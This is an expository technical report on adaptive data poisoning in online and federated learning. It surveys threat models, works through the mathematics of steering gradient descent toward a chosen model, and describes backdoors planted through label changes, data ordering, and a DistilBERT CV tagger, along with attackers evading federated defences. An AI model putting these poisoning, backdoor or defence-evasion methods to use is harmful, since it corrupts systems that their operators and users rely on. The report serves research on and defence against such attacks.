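# Adaptive data poisoning in online and federated learning

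## Background: gradient descent on data that other people supply

Adaptive data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system that keeps training on data from outsiders, one of whom is the attacker. Before sending more data, the attacker looks at the current model and picks examples that will push the next version in a chosen direction. In ordinary data poisoning, attackers choose all their examples before training starts.

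Many systems train on data that other people supply. In federated learning, a model trains on data that stays with the people or companies who hold it. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists among its uses next-word prediction in Google's Gboard phone keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating of small firms at WeBank. Developers of language models also fine-tune them on feedback from unvetted users. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives that practice as a reason to study attackers who respond to training as it happens.

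### Loss, gradient and update

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the symbol θ stands for all of them together. A training example z is typically an input paired with its correct answer. The loss ℓ(θ, z) is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on that example. Its gradient, ∇ℓ(θ, z), is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small move against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats that move:

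θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), z(t))

Here t counts the steps, z(t) is the example used at step t, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

In offline training, the learner holds a complete dataset and usually passes over it many times. In online learning, the learner updates its model on each example as it arrives in a stream. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, point out that this changes an attacker's problem in two ways. An altered example at step t affects every model after step t, because each update starts from the result of the last. The order of the data also matters, so the same altered example can do more damage at one place in the stream than at another.

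The gradient depends on the current parameters as well as on the example, so an attacker benefits from seeing the model. Logistic regression, for example, is a standard method for sorting inputs x into two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), and its gradient is −yx multiplied by the factor 1/(1 + exp(y θ·x)). If the current model classifies the example correctly with y θ·x = 5, the factor is about 0.007 and the example barely changes the parameters. If the model gets the example wrong by the same margin, y θ·x = −5, the factor is about 0.993, which makes the gradient nearly 150 times larger for the same example.

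### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning for phones, where the useful data (everything a person types, for instance) is private and often too bulky to upload. The participants that hold data are the clients. A central server coordinates them in rounds, and in the method called federated averaging a round goes like this:

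1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters θ(t).
2. Each chosen client starts from θ(t) and runs gradient descent on its own data, usually for many steps. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes over them in batches of ten takes 300 steps.
3. Each client k returns its new parameters θₖ(t+1), or equivalently the change from θ(t). The data stay where they are.
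4. The server averages what comes back, weighting each client by its number of examples nₖ: θ(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) θₖ(t+1), where n is the total number of examples across the clients in the round.

If each client takes one step using the average gradient gₖ over all its data, then θₖ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηgₖ. The server's average is then θ(t) − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ, which is exactly one step of gradient descent on the pooled data. With more local steps the match is only approximate. McMahan and colleagues accepted this because communication was the bottleneck, and in their experiments federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the one-step version.

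Under the plain average, every client in the round directly affects the next model, in proportion to nₖ. Some servers instead use a robust aggregation rule, which limits the effect of a few bad updates.

This arrangement helps an attacker who controls a client. The server sends the client the current model whenever it selects that client. It also never sees the client's data, so, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes, poisoned examples don't need plausible labels.

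How often the attacker gets a turn is another matter. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give orders of magnitude for training on phones: 50 to 5,000 devices per round, from a population of a million to ten billion, over 500 to 10,000 rounds. The owner of a single phone might take part once, or never. Federated learning among organisations such as hospitals or banks typically has between 2 and 100 clients, and most of them join every round. One compromised hospital out of ten gives the attacker a poisoned share of 0.1 at every step, along with a view of every model the server sends out. (The poisoned share, ε, is the fraction of data points or of clients that the attacker controls at each step.)

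### What an attacker can send, and to what end

In data poisoning, an attacker changes a model by supplying chosen training examples, and the gradient is computed correctly from them. In a gradient attack, the attacker instead sends the server an arbitrary vector in place of a gradient or model update. Researchers also call gradient attacks model poisoning or Byzantine attacks. The term "Byzantine" comes from a fault model in distributed computing in which a failed machine may output anything.

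The kind of attack possible depends on what the attacker controls. Someone typing on a phone keyboard supplies data, while someone who has rewritten the phone's training software can send any vector. If the operator collects examples centrally and computes all the gradients itself, outsiders can only poison the data. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) observe that critics have sometimes called the Byzantine assumption unrealistic, since many of the machines involved are trustworthy, and that data poisoning seems much more realistic.

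An attacker can turn any data poisoning into a gradient attack by computing the gradients of the poisoned examples and sending those, as *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) points out. It is much less obvious that any gradient attack can be turned into data poisoning, because a freely chosen vector might not be the gradient of any permissible example.

Attackers also have different goals. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the model useless on ordinary inputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an early case in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce a chosen error, or a chosen model, while much else stays normal. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the error appears only when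 the input contains a chosen trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and gets the model to label them "bird". The attacker can then add the mark to any picture of a green car to make the model label it "bird".

The boundaries between attack types are loose. An attack that ruins a model for everyone except a small group of users falls between availability and targeted attacks, and Avent and colleagues treat the whole range as a continuum. The distinction still matters to whoever runs the system, because an availability attack usually shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures, as NIST notes, whereas a backdoor can leave those figures almost unchanged.

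### From a fixed dataset to a stream

The earliest poisoning attack that NIST records dates from 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Most of the research that followed assumed a fixed dataset, as Wang and Chaudhuri noted in 2018, and Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) still wrote in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that attackers usually craft data poison once and for all. A static attacker fixes all the poisoned data before training starts. When data arrives in a stream, an attacker can act repeatedly during training. Each update produces a new θ(t), and an adaptive attacker, in the sense used in this report, observes it, or the training so far, before choosing the next poisoned example. If the last few examples had less effect than planned, the attacker can compensate with the next ones.

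One early exception is *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), which studies a detector that keeps a running average of normal network traffic and raises an alarm when an item lies too far from it. The attacker always knows the current average and feeds in points that gradually drag it towards a malicious item, until that item no longer looks abnormal. Nelson and Joseph had analysed a version of the same problem in 2006.

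Real incidents have also depended on continual updating, and NIST lists three of them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company withdrew it in less than 24 hours. In campaigns around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter. People also submitted many near-identical ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify that ransomware family. In each case, people prepared the poison after the system was running, knowing it would keep learning. NIST describes bulk submissions, not examples computed from the model's parameters, so these incidents are evidence that attackers can exploit continual updating, but not that anyone outside research has done so with the precision described in the literature.

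### A running example: estimating a mean

The smallest useful case has a single parameter. The learner wants the mean of a stream of numbers and keeps a current estimate θ(t). Its loss on a number z is ½(z − θ)², half the squared distance, and the gradient of that loss is θ − z. Putting this into the gradient-descent formula gives

θ(t+1) = (1−η)θ(t) + ηz(t)

so each new estimate is a blend of the old estimate and the newest data point. Bose and colleagues use this rule to illustrate their method, with an added term that pulls the estimate towards zero. It is also one of the update rules that Kloft and Laskov consider for their detector, with η equal to 1/n for a memory of n points.

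The following example was worked out for this report and is not a published result. Suppose the clean data have mean 0 and variance 1, and η = 0.1. The newest point has a weight of 0.1 in the estimate, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. Without an attacker, the estimate eventually fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of √(η/(2−η)), about 0.23.

Now suppose that each arriving point is poisoned with probability ε = 0.05, independently of the others, and that the attacker may choose any value between −10 and 10. The range must be limited because otherwise an attacker could move an estimate of 0 to 100 in one step by sending 1,000. Published analyses impose similar limits for the same reason. Wang and Chaudhuri, for example, assume that the learner forces every incoming example into a bounded feasible set.

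The simplest attack is to send 10 every time. The average incoming point is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the average estimate follows

E[θ(t+1)] = 0.9 E[θ(t)] + 0.1 × 0.5

The average estimate, E[θ], stops changing when it equals 0.5. Starting from an estimate of 0, the average after t steps is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ), which is about 0.33 after ten steps and 0.497 after fifty. The learning rate affects how quickly the average approaches 0.5 but not where it ends up.

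Any single run fluctuates much more than the average. A poisoned point that arrives when the estimate is 0.5 raises it to 1.45 in one step. Each clean point that follows lowers the estimate by roughly a tenth of its value, until another poisoned point arrives. On average, one point in twenty is poisoned. The long-run shift of 0.5 is a little over twice the standard deviation of the clean estimate.

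If M is the largest value the attacker may send, the long-run shift is ε × M, so doubling either the share ε or the permitted range doubles the shift. The average estimate settles at 1.0 if ε rises to 0.1 and the range stays the same, or if ε stays at 0.05 and the range widens to run from −20 to 20. If the clean mean were μ instead of 0, the shift would be ε × (M − μ), where M − μ is the distance from the clean mean to the upper edge of the range. The attacker in this calculation is static, since it can send 10 at every step without knowing θ(t).

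## What the attacker sees, controls and wants

In the mean-estimation example, the attacker could send 10 at every turn without looking at the model. In other cases, looking may help, depending on what else the attacker knows and is allowed to do. Published threat models differ widely on both. Researchers also use the word "adaptive" for three different abilities.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

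Here, "adaptive" keeps its earlier meaning of reacting to the model during training. Bose and colleagues call such an attacker dynamic.

In statistics, "adaptive" usually describes an attacker who sees the drawn sample before corrupting it. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares this sample-aware attacker with an oblivious one. The sample-aware attacker looks at all the clean points and then replaces up to a share ε of them. The oblivious attacker must choose a corrupted distribution, within distance ε of the clean one, before sampling begins. Blanc and Valiant prove that a learner that needs n points can make the two attackers almost equally powerful by collecting a larger sample of m points and running its usual method on a random n of them. The sample-aware attacker sees all m points but can't tell which n the learner will use.

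The larger sample may have to be enormous. In their theorem, its size m grows as n⁴(ln d)²/δ⁴, where d is the number of options the attacker has for each point and δ is the largest permitted gap between the two attackers' chances of success. If the attacker can only keep or delete points, then d = 2, and for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ points, leaving out a constant factor that the theorem doesn't state. Some increase is unavoidable. In one of their examples, the learner estimates how many of N possible values a uniform distribution takes, and the attacker can delete points. Ignoring logarithmic factors, √N samples are enough against the oblivious attacker, but the learner needs about N against the sample-aware one. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) had already proved the equivalence for attackers who only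 add points, and for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages.

These theorems concern a sample that the learner receives all at once, so there is no intermediate model to watch, and they don't settle whether seeing θ(t) helps the attacker. Subsampling works by hiding the learner's random choice, but an attacker who watches the model during training can see the effects of such choices.

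The remaining meaning is common in work on federated learning, where an "adaptive" attacker often means one who knows the defence. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, complain that papers define the term differently, which makes their defences hard to compare. The usual defence-aware attacker trains a poisoned model on a combined loss:

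L = α L(attack) + (1−α) L(evade)

L(attack) is low when the model does well on both the ordinary task and the backdoor. L(evade) is low when the quantity the defence checks looks normal. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. If the defence checks several quantities, training may neglect those with small losses. For example, an evasion loss of 0.0001 has almost no influence next to a main loss of 10 and another evasion loss of 1. Krauß and Dmitrienko's stronger attacker first rescales the losses to a common size, and they report that it got past all nine existing defences they tested.

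Knowing the defence and reacting to the model are independent abilities. An attacker can design poisoned data around a known filter without seeing the model, or follow every version of the model without knowing that a filter exists. A defence that stops a defence-aware attacker in one round may still fail against an adaptive attacker who spreads the damage over many rounds.

### How much of the stream the attacker can foresee

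Wang and Chaudhuri assume the attacker knows the whole data stream in order, the model class, the training algorithm and its settings, and any defence. The attacker may alter up to K examples anywhere in the stream, as long as the altered examples stay inside the feasible set.

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two settings by what the attacker wants. In the semi-online setting, the learner trains on a stream but uses only the final model, so the attacker tries to maximise the damage f(θ(T)) at the last step T. In the fully-online setting, the learner uses its model throughout, as a tool for predicting share prices might, so the attacker tries to maximise the sum of f(θ(t)) over all steps. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, attacks on the final model mostly altered examples near the end of the stream, while attacks on the whole sequence tended to start early. They found the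 semi-online setting more vulnerable, and conjecture that a single final model depends heavily on fewer examples than the whole sequence of models does.

By the definition used here, their attacker is static, because it can fix all K changes before training starts, although Bose and colleagues class the work with dynamic attacks. Fixing the changes early does not weaken the attack, because the attacker knows the starting parameters, the update rule and every future example, and so can calculate each θ(t) without watching the training. Seeing the model can help only an attacker who is uncertain about something, such as the data still to come, the learner's random choices, or what other participants will send.

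*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker that knows the update rule, the starting model and all the data so far, but not the future data or the distribution it comes from. At each step, the attacker sees the next clean item and may replace it before the learner gets it. It can change any number of items, but its objective includes a penalty that grows with the size of each change and another for every step at which the model isn't what the attacker wants.

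They call an attacker who knows the future stream "clairvoyant", and count Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker as one. In a toy experiment, the clean data came in two clusters centred on −1 and +1. The learner tracked the two cluster centres, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 if it did nothing, 1,265 if it planned ahead using an estimate of the distribution, and 1,256 if it was clairvoyant. Knowing the future therefore reduced the cost by less than 1% compared with planning from an estimate. But the clean data were independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so the attacker could simulate plausible futures from what it had already seen. This would be harder with a stream that drifts or changes abruptly.

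### Who chooses the attacker's turns

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker chooses which K positions in the data stream to poison, whereas in the model of Bose and colleagues the positions are random. At each step, Bose and colleagues' attacker sees the full training history and submits a point from an allowed set. The learner receives that point with probability ε and a fresh clean one otherwise. Bose and colleagues let the attacker see everything about the training because they want worst-case bounds, and because people can sometimes infer a model's hidden parameters from its predictions alone.

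The timing of poisoned points can matter more than their number. In the earlier mean-estimation example, with η = 0.1, a clean mean of 0 and a stream of 400 points, an attacker with ε = 0.05 gets 20 turns on average, scattered at random. Sending 10 each time shifts the average estimate by 0.5. An attacker who can choose 20 turns and cares only about the final estimate can take the last 20, which brings that estimate to an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 8.8. Both attackers are static and poison about 5% of the stream.

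In 2017, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody introduced a more restricted version of random turns called p-tampering. The attacker can tamper with each example with independent probability p. The attacker sees the current example and all earlier ones, and may replace the current one only with a correctly labelled example that the clean distribution could have produced, so inspecting the poisoned examples one by one would not reveal a false one.

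Even this attacker can raise the error of any learner on a test example chosen in advance, as long as the learner sometimes gets that example wrong. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, prove a lower bound on the increase. Let μ be the average loss on the chosen example without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ν be the variance of that loss over random training sets. The attacker can then raise the average by an amount arbitrarily close to

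pν / (1 + pμ − p)

or more. For a learner with no randomness of its own that is simply right or wrong, ν = μ(1−μ). If it starts out wrong 10% of the time, p = 0.05 raises that to at least about 10.5%, and p = 0.5 to about 18%. The bound covers every learner, and particular ones may suffer more.

To evaluate a candidate example, the attacker runs the learner on simulated clean continuations of the stream and estimates the final error. It tends to keep candidates that raise the estimate and redraw the others. In a weaker form of the attack, which Mahloujifar and colleagues call p-resetting, the attacker can only keep the drawn example or replace it with one fresh random draw. The guaranteed increase is then pν/(1 + pμ), about 4 percentage points in the case with p = 0.5.

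When the attacker's turns come at random, seeing the drawn example before replacing it doesn't help, because the attacker can draw another like it from the same distribution. It does help when the attacker can choose which examples to replace. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 20, all equally likely, and the learner must decide between a rule that labels every number 0 and a rule that labels 20 as 1 and the rest as 0. An attacker who may replace 10% of the examples substitutes a correctly labelled 19 for each 20. Since 20 makes up only 5% of the data, the attacker can almost certainly replace every 20 in a long stream. The learner then gets no evidence about the label of 20, so its error averages about 2.5% across the two rules, however much data it collects.

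An attacker who must commit to each replacement before seeing the example can't do this. The (1−p)n examples left unchanged form an ordinary clean sample. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that if some rule fits the clean data perfectly, a learner that picks any rule consistent with everything it has seen keeps the guarantee it would have with those (1−p)n examples alone. This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, because their oblivious attacker can adopt the policy "turn every 20 into a 19" before the draw. Its changes can therefore depend on each example's value, which is what matters in this case.

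### Changing only the order of clean data

Under p-tampering, the attacker changes the mix of examples without making any of them false. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) tested how much this kind of control can affect neural networks. Their attacker sits inside the learner's own data pipeline, for instance in the storage system or the sampling code, and chooses which clean examples the learner sees next, but doesn't supply any data.

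An approximate formula for one pass over the data shows where the order enters. The learner processes data in batches, small groups of examples whose average gradient gives one step. If gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting parameters θ(1), and Hⱼ is the corresponding matrix of second derivatives, then after N batches

θ(N+1) ≈ θ(1) − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ Hⱼgₖ

The attacker can change the double sum by reordering the batches, because it pairs each batch with the ones before it. The first sum is the same in any order.

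In the main experiments, the attacker had no access to the model. It trained a smaller substitute model on the same batches and watched for one epoch (one full pass over the data) without interfering. It then sorted the data by the substitute's loss, for example from lowest to highest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, normal training reached 90.5% test accuracy. Rearranging whole batches reduced this to 78–80%. Rearranging individual images across batches reduced it to 26–31%, but those are the best scores from each run, reached in the first epoch before the attack began. In almost all later epochs, the model did little better than chance. On AG News, a text dataset, rearranging whole batches had almost no effect.

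Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images. They calculated the gradient that images carrying the trigger would produce, then searched 300 random batches of clean images for one with a similar gradient. Here the attacker could repeat or omit images, so it controlled how often each appeared as well as the order. In one test, the attacker had direct access to the model, the batch size was 32, and the trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of images with the trigger, compared with over 99% after training on real triggered images and 11% with no attack. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed.

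The results depended heavily on the trigger and the target class. The 91% figure had a standard deviation of 13 points across target classes. It fell to 56% when the attacker had to use a substitute model, and a trigger made of nine white lines reached only 34% even with direct access. Still, for some triggers, an attacker could install a backdoor just by controlling which clean examples the learner samples, which leaves no false examples to detect.

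### The position of a client in federated learning

The server sends out the current model at the start of each round, so an attacker who can read a selected client's copy has the latest version even after missing many rounds.

How often the attacker can act depends on how many clients it controls. Suppose the server picks 1,000 phones per round from a million, and the attacker has 100 of them. At least one compromised phone then takes part in about 95 of every 1,000 rounds. The attacker doesn't choose which rounds these are, and honest clients can undo some of its work in between. This is closer to the setting of Bose and colleagues, where the attacker's turns are random, than to that of Wang and Chaudhuri, where the attacker chooses its places. An attacker that controls a hospital that joins every round can act in all of them.

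The attacker doesn't see the other clients' data or, normally, their updates in the current round. But if the server takes a plain average and selects the attacker two rounds in a row, the attacker can compare the two models it received, subtract its own contribution, and recover the average change made by the other clients.

Some theoretical work assumes a stronger attacker than this. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) considers an attacker who controls k of m data providers and keeps each one's data within statistical distance p of honest data. It proves that the attacker can raise the average error on a chosen example by an amount proportional to pk/m, provided the error isn't negligible to begin with. Federated learning is a special case of this setting, but *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* points out that the result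 assumes the attacker knows the honest parties' updates.

Krauß and Dmitrienko assume that the attacker controls the client's whole device and can mount a gradient attack. The attacker can change the training procedure, edit the finished parameters and use extra hardware. In their setting, the server weights all clients equally because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

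An attacker who controls only the data has less freedom. They can adapt between rounds by choosing a new dataset each time the server selects the client, but they can't react between the local steps that the client's ordinary software takes within a round. They may also be unable to read the model's parameters. Someone who only types on a phone, for example, sees just the keyboard's suggestions.

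### The threat models compared

| Attacker | What it sees | What it changes | When it acts | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-aware attacker of Blanc and Valiant | The whole clean sample | Any points in it | Once, before training | A share ε of the sample |
| Wang and Chaudhuri | The whole stream, the learner and its defence | Examples, within a feasible set | At places it chooses; can plan them all in advance | K examples |
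| Zhang and colleagues | The current model, the update rule and the data so far, including the next item | The next item | Every step | No cap; larger changes cost more |
| Bose and colleagues | The full training history, but not the clean draw | Submits a point from an allowed set | Every step, but the point counts only with probability ε | A share ε on average |
| p-tampering, Mahloujifar and colleagues | The examples so far and the one just drawn | Swaps in a correctly labelled example | At random turns | Probability p per example |
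| Chosen turns, Mahloujifar and colleagues | The same as in p-tampering | The same as in p-tampering | At turns it chooses after seeing the example | A share p of the examples |
| Shumailov and colleagues | The training data, plus the model or a substitute | The order or selection of clean examples | During training, from inside the data pipeline | No false examples; some versions also forbid repeats |
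| Federated client, data only | The current model when selected, if it can read it | Its own training data | Once per round in which the server selects it | Its share of the selected clients |
| Federated client, software too, Krauß and Dmitrienko | The current model when selected, and the server's defence | The whole update | Once per round in which the server selects it | Fewer than half of the clients in a round |

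## Steering one step of gradient descent by choosing the data

An attacker who sees each version of the model and supplies a share of the data for every step can sometimes control exactly where the next update moves the model. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out what data this takes. They study groups of ordinary users who coordinate the data they send to a company's learning system, such as freelancers who want a platform to recognise their skills. They call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the members pursue legitimate interests that happen to differ from the company's. But the equations depend only on gradients and the size of the group, so they apply equally to an attacker.

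### The gradient the attacker needs

At each step, a share 1−ε of the learner's data is clean and a share ε comes from the attacker. Let g₀(θ) be the average gradient of the clean data at the current parameters, and a(θ) the average gradient of the attacker's data. The learner then follows the gradient of the mixture:

(1−ε) g₀(θ) + ε a(θ)

The attacker wants to drive the learner to a target model θ†, so it tries to make this mixture equal to ξ(θ − θ†), where ξ is a positive number that sets the speed. The vector θ − θ† points from the target to the current model. Since the learner moves against the gradient, the model moves straight towards the target. Solving for the attacker's part gives

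a(θ) = −((1−ε)/ε) g₀(θ) + (ξ/ε)(θ − θ†)

The first term cancels the clean data's effect on the update, and the second moves θ towards the target. A steering distribution is a data distribution whose average gradient at the current θ equals a(θ). Hardt and colleagues call it a gradient-redirecting distribution, and their ξ is ξ/ε in this report's notation. Both terms usually change as θ changes, so the attacker generally needs a new steering distribution after every update.

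An attacker who can mount a gradient attack can send a(θ) directly and needs no data. Other attackers need examples that produce a(θ), and whether real examples can do so depends on the model and on what the learner accepts.

### The convergence theorem

If the attacker succeeds at step t, the update is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηξ(θ(t) − θ†). Subtracting θ† from both sides gives

θ(t+1) − θ† = (1 − ηξ)(θ(t) − θ†)

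Each step therefore multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηξ. Hardt and colleagues require ξ to be below 1/η, which keeps this factor between 0 and 1, so the model never overshoots. With η = 0.1 and ξ = 0.5, the factor is 0.95, and the distance halves about every 14 steps.

The theorem repeats this argument over T steps. Suppose the attacker can find a steering distribution at every point on the straight line from the starting model θ(0) to θ†. Then

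‖θ(T) − θ†‖ ≤ (1 − ηξₘᵢₙ)ᵀ ‖θ(0) − θ†‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The attacker may use a different ξ at different points, and ξₘᵢₙ is the smallest of them, which must be above zero. The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees θ(t) before choosing its data, that the learning rate is constant, and that the learner uses the exact average gradient of the mixture, with no randomness from sampling.

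The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex. Many convergence proofs do, because a convex loss has no separate valleys where gradient descent could get stuck, but neural network losses aren't convex. The clean loss affects the update only through g₀(θ) at the current point, and the attacker cancels that term. The learner then follows the gradient of ½ξ‖θ − θ†‖², a convex function with its lowest point at the target, so it moves toward the target whatever the shape of the clean loss.

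But the attacker needs suitable data at every point along the path. Suppose the clean loss has one parameter and equals ¼(θ² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and +1 and a local maximum between them. An attacker with ε = 0.05 wants to move the model from −1 to +1. The clean gradient, θ³ − θ, is zero at both minima but reaches about 0.38 on the way up, near θ = −0.58. To move the model past that point, the attacker needs a gradient more than 19 times as large, or above about 7.3. If no permitted example has a gradient larger than 5, the model gets stuck at about −0.83 and never reaches +1, even though it would stay there without further poison.

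Hardt and colleagues summarise the condition as requiring a path from the initial model to the target along which the gradients on clean data stay small. The theorem itself covers only the straight-line path. With more than one parameter, an attacker might avoid a region where these gradients are large by steering towards a series of intermediate targets, since the same argument applies to each straight segment.

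### The running example

To match the theorem, suppose the learner estimating a mean now averages each step over a large batch, and the attacker supplies 5% of that batch. As before, η = 0.1, the clean mean is 0, and the attacker can send values between −10 and 10. The attacker wants the estimate to settle at 0.4 and chooses ξ = 0.5.

The average clean gradient at θ is θ itself, and a poisoned value z has the gradient θ − z. The formula for a(θ) becomes

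θ − z = −19θ + 10(θ − 0.4)

so z = 4 + 10θ. The attacker sends 4 when the estimate is 0, 6 when it is 0.2, and 8 when it is 0.4. The estimate follows θ(t+1) = 0.95θ(t) + 0.02. Starting from 0, it reaches 0.16 after ten steps and 0.37 after fifty.

The attacker can't stop once the estimate reaches 0.4, because the clean data would pull it back to 0. To hold the estimate at any target θ†, the attacker has to keep sending θ†/ε, or 20 times the target. A target of 0.6 would require values of 12. With a limit of 10, the attacker can't hold the estimate above 0.5 on average, the same maximum as for the static attacker who always sends 10.

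A static attacker can also hold the model at 0.4 by sending 8 every time. When ξ = 1, the terms containing θ in the steering formula cancel, so the required value is 8 regardless of the current model.

| Speed ξ | Value sent at 0 | Value sent at 0.2 | Value sent at 0.4 | Estimate after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.16 |
| 1 (static) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.26 |
| 1.25 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.29 |

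A constant ξ above 1.25 would require values over 10 at the start. So in this simple convex problem, when the attacker knows the clean mean, seeing the model makes the attack only slightly faster and doesn't let it move the model any farther.

### Misjudging the clean gradient

The formula contains g₀(θ), which the attacker usually has to estimate. Suppose the estimate differs from the true value by an error e. With the wrong value in the formula, the gradient of the mixture becomes ξ(θ − θ†) − (1−ε)e, and if e stays the same, the model settles at

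θ† + (1−ε)e/ξ

The factor 1/ε cancels, so a small share doesn't magnify the error. A larger ξ reduces the error, but only if the attacker can produce the larger gradients that it usually requires.

If the clean mean in the running example is 0.1 but the attacker believes it is 0, the estimate settles at 0.59 instead of 0.4. An attacker who watches the model will see this and can work out the true clean mean, then hold the estimate at 0.4 by sending 6.1. A static attacker who made the same mistake and sent 8 every time would end at about 0.5 and couldn't correct it. Being able to correct such mistakes is a larger benefit of seeing the model than the small gain in speed.

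With more parameters, an attacker who knows the learning rate can use the last update to calculate the clean gradient at the previous model, much as a federated client can recover the other clients' average change. When steps are small, this is a good guess for the current gradient. A federated client can also compute gradients on its own honest data, although other clients' data may differ. Hardt and colleagues note that users who pool their data can estimate population statistics that no single user could. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) addresses this problem for groups that must judge an action's likely effect before they risk changing their data. It develops methods that use only quantities a group can infer from the data it observes, and tests them on product evaluations.

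### Small shares

To hold the model at a target, an attacker who controls a share ε of the data must produce a gradient opposite to the clean gradient and (1−ε)/ε times as long. This factor is 9 for a share of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. If the longest gradient that permitted data can produce in the required direction has length G, the attacker can hold a target only if the clean gradient there is no longer than εG/(1−ε). An attacker with a small share can therefore hold only targets that are already nearly optimal for the clean data.

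Hardt and colleagues prove a matching result for a learner that finds the exact minimum of a convex loss. The group can make θ† the minimum if its share is at least

‖g₀(θ†)‖ / (G + ‖g₀(θ†)‖)

In the running example, the clean gradient at 0.4 is 0.4, and the largest gradient the attacker can produce there is 9.6, so a 4% share of the data is enough. The attacker can choose this data in advance because the gradients only have to balance at the target.

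They also bound the shortfall when the group is too small. If the loss curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least μ, the learner ends no further from the target than

((1−ε)‖g₀(θ†)‖ − εG)/μ

For the impossible target of 0.6, this gives (0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 9.4)/1 = 0.1, which matches the ceiling of 0.5.

A small group can still achieve a lot if its goal barely conflicts with the clean data. Hardt and colleagues tested this by training the language model DistilBERT more than 2,000 times to tag freelancers' CVs with IT skills, using 25,000 of their nearly 30,000 CVs for training. The group inserted a rare dash after every 20 words of its members' CVs and changed the label to a chosen skill. Altering fewer than 125 CVs, under 0.5% of the training set, was enough to make the model consistently assign that skill to any CV containing the dashes. In the terms used here, this is a backdoor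 planted by a static group. The experiments don't test steering, so only its proof supports the steering theorem.

When the group could only insert dashes into CVs that already had the chosen skill, without changing labels, it had to alter about 10% of those CVs, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset depending on the skill. The model then included the skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

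The ratio (1−ε)/ε also appears in their theory of these experiments. If the group can change labels and the classifier fits the mixture perfectly, the proportion of inputs on which the signal works is at least

1 − ((1−ε)/ε) Δu

Here u is the probability that a clean input already contains the signal, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the clean data favour some other label on such inputs. With a share of 0.5%, the ratio is 199. If one clean input in 10,000 contains the signal, the group succeeds on at least 98% of inputs, even with Δ = 1, because it has very few clean examples to cancel out.

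A group's size in these formulas isn't always its share of the data. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, found that a group's effective size and its success depend heavily on the learning algorithm. One method they studied trains the model to do well on whichever group has the worst error. This method doesn't follow the plain average gradient, so an attacker who used its share of the data as ε could miscalculate.

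### Clipped and noisy gradients

A learner can also change the gradients before using them. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a common method of protecting privacy, clips each example's gradient by shortening it to a maximum length C if it is longer. It then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before dividing by the batch size. This is meant to limit how much anyone can learn from the model about a single person's record, but it also interferes with steering.

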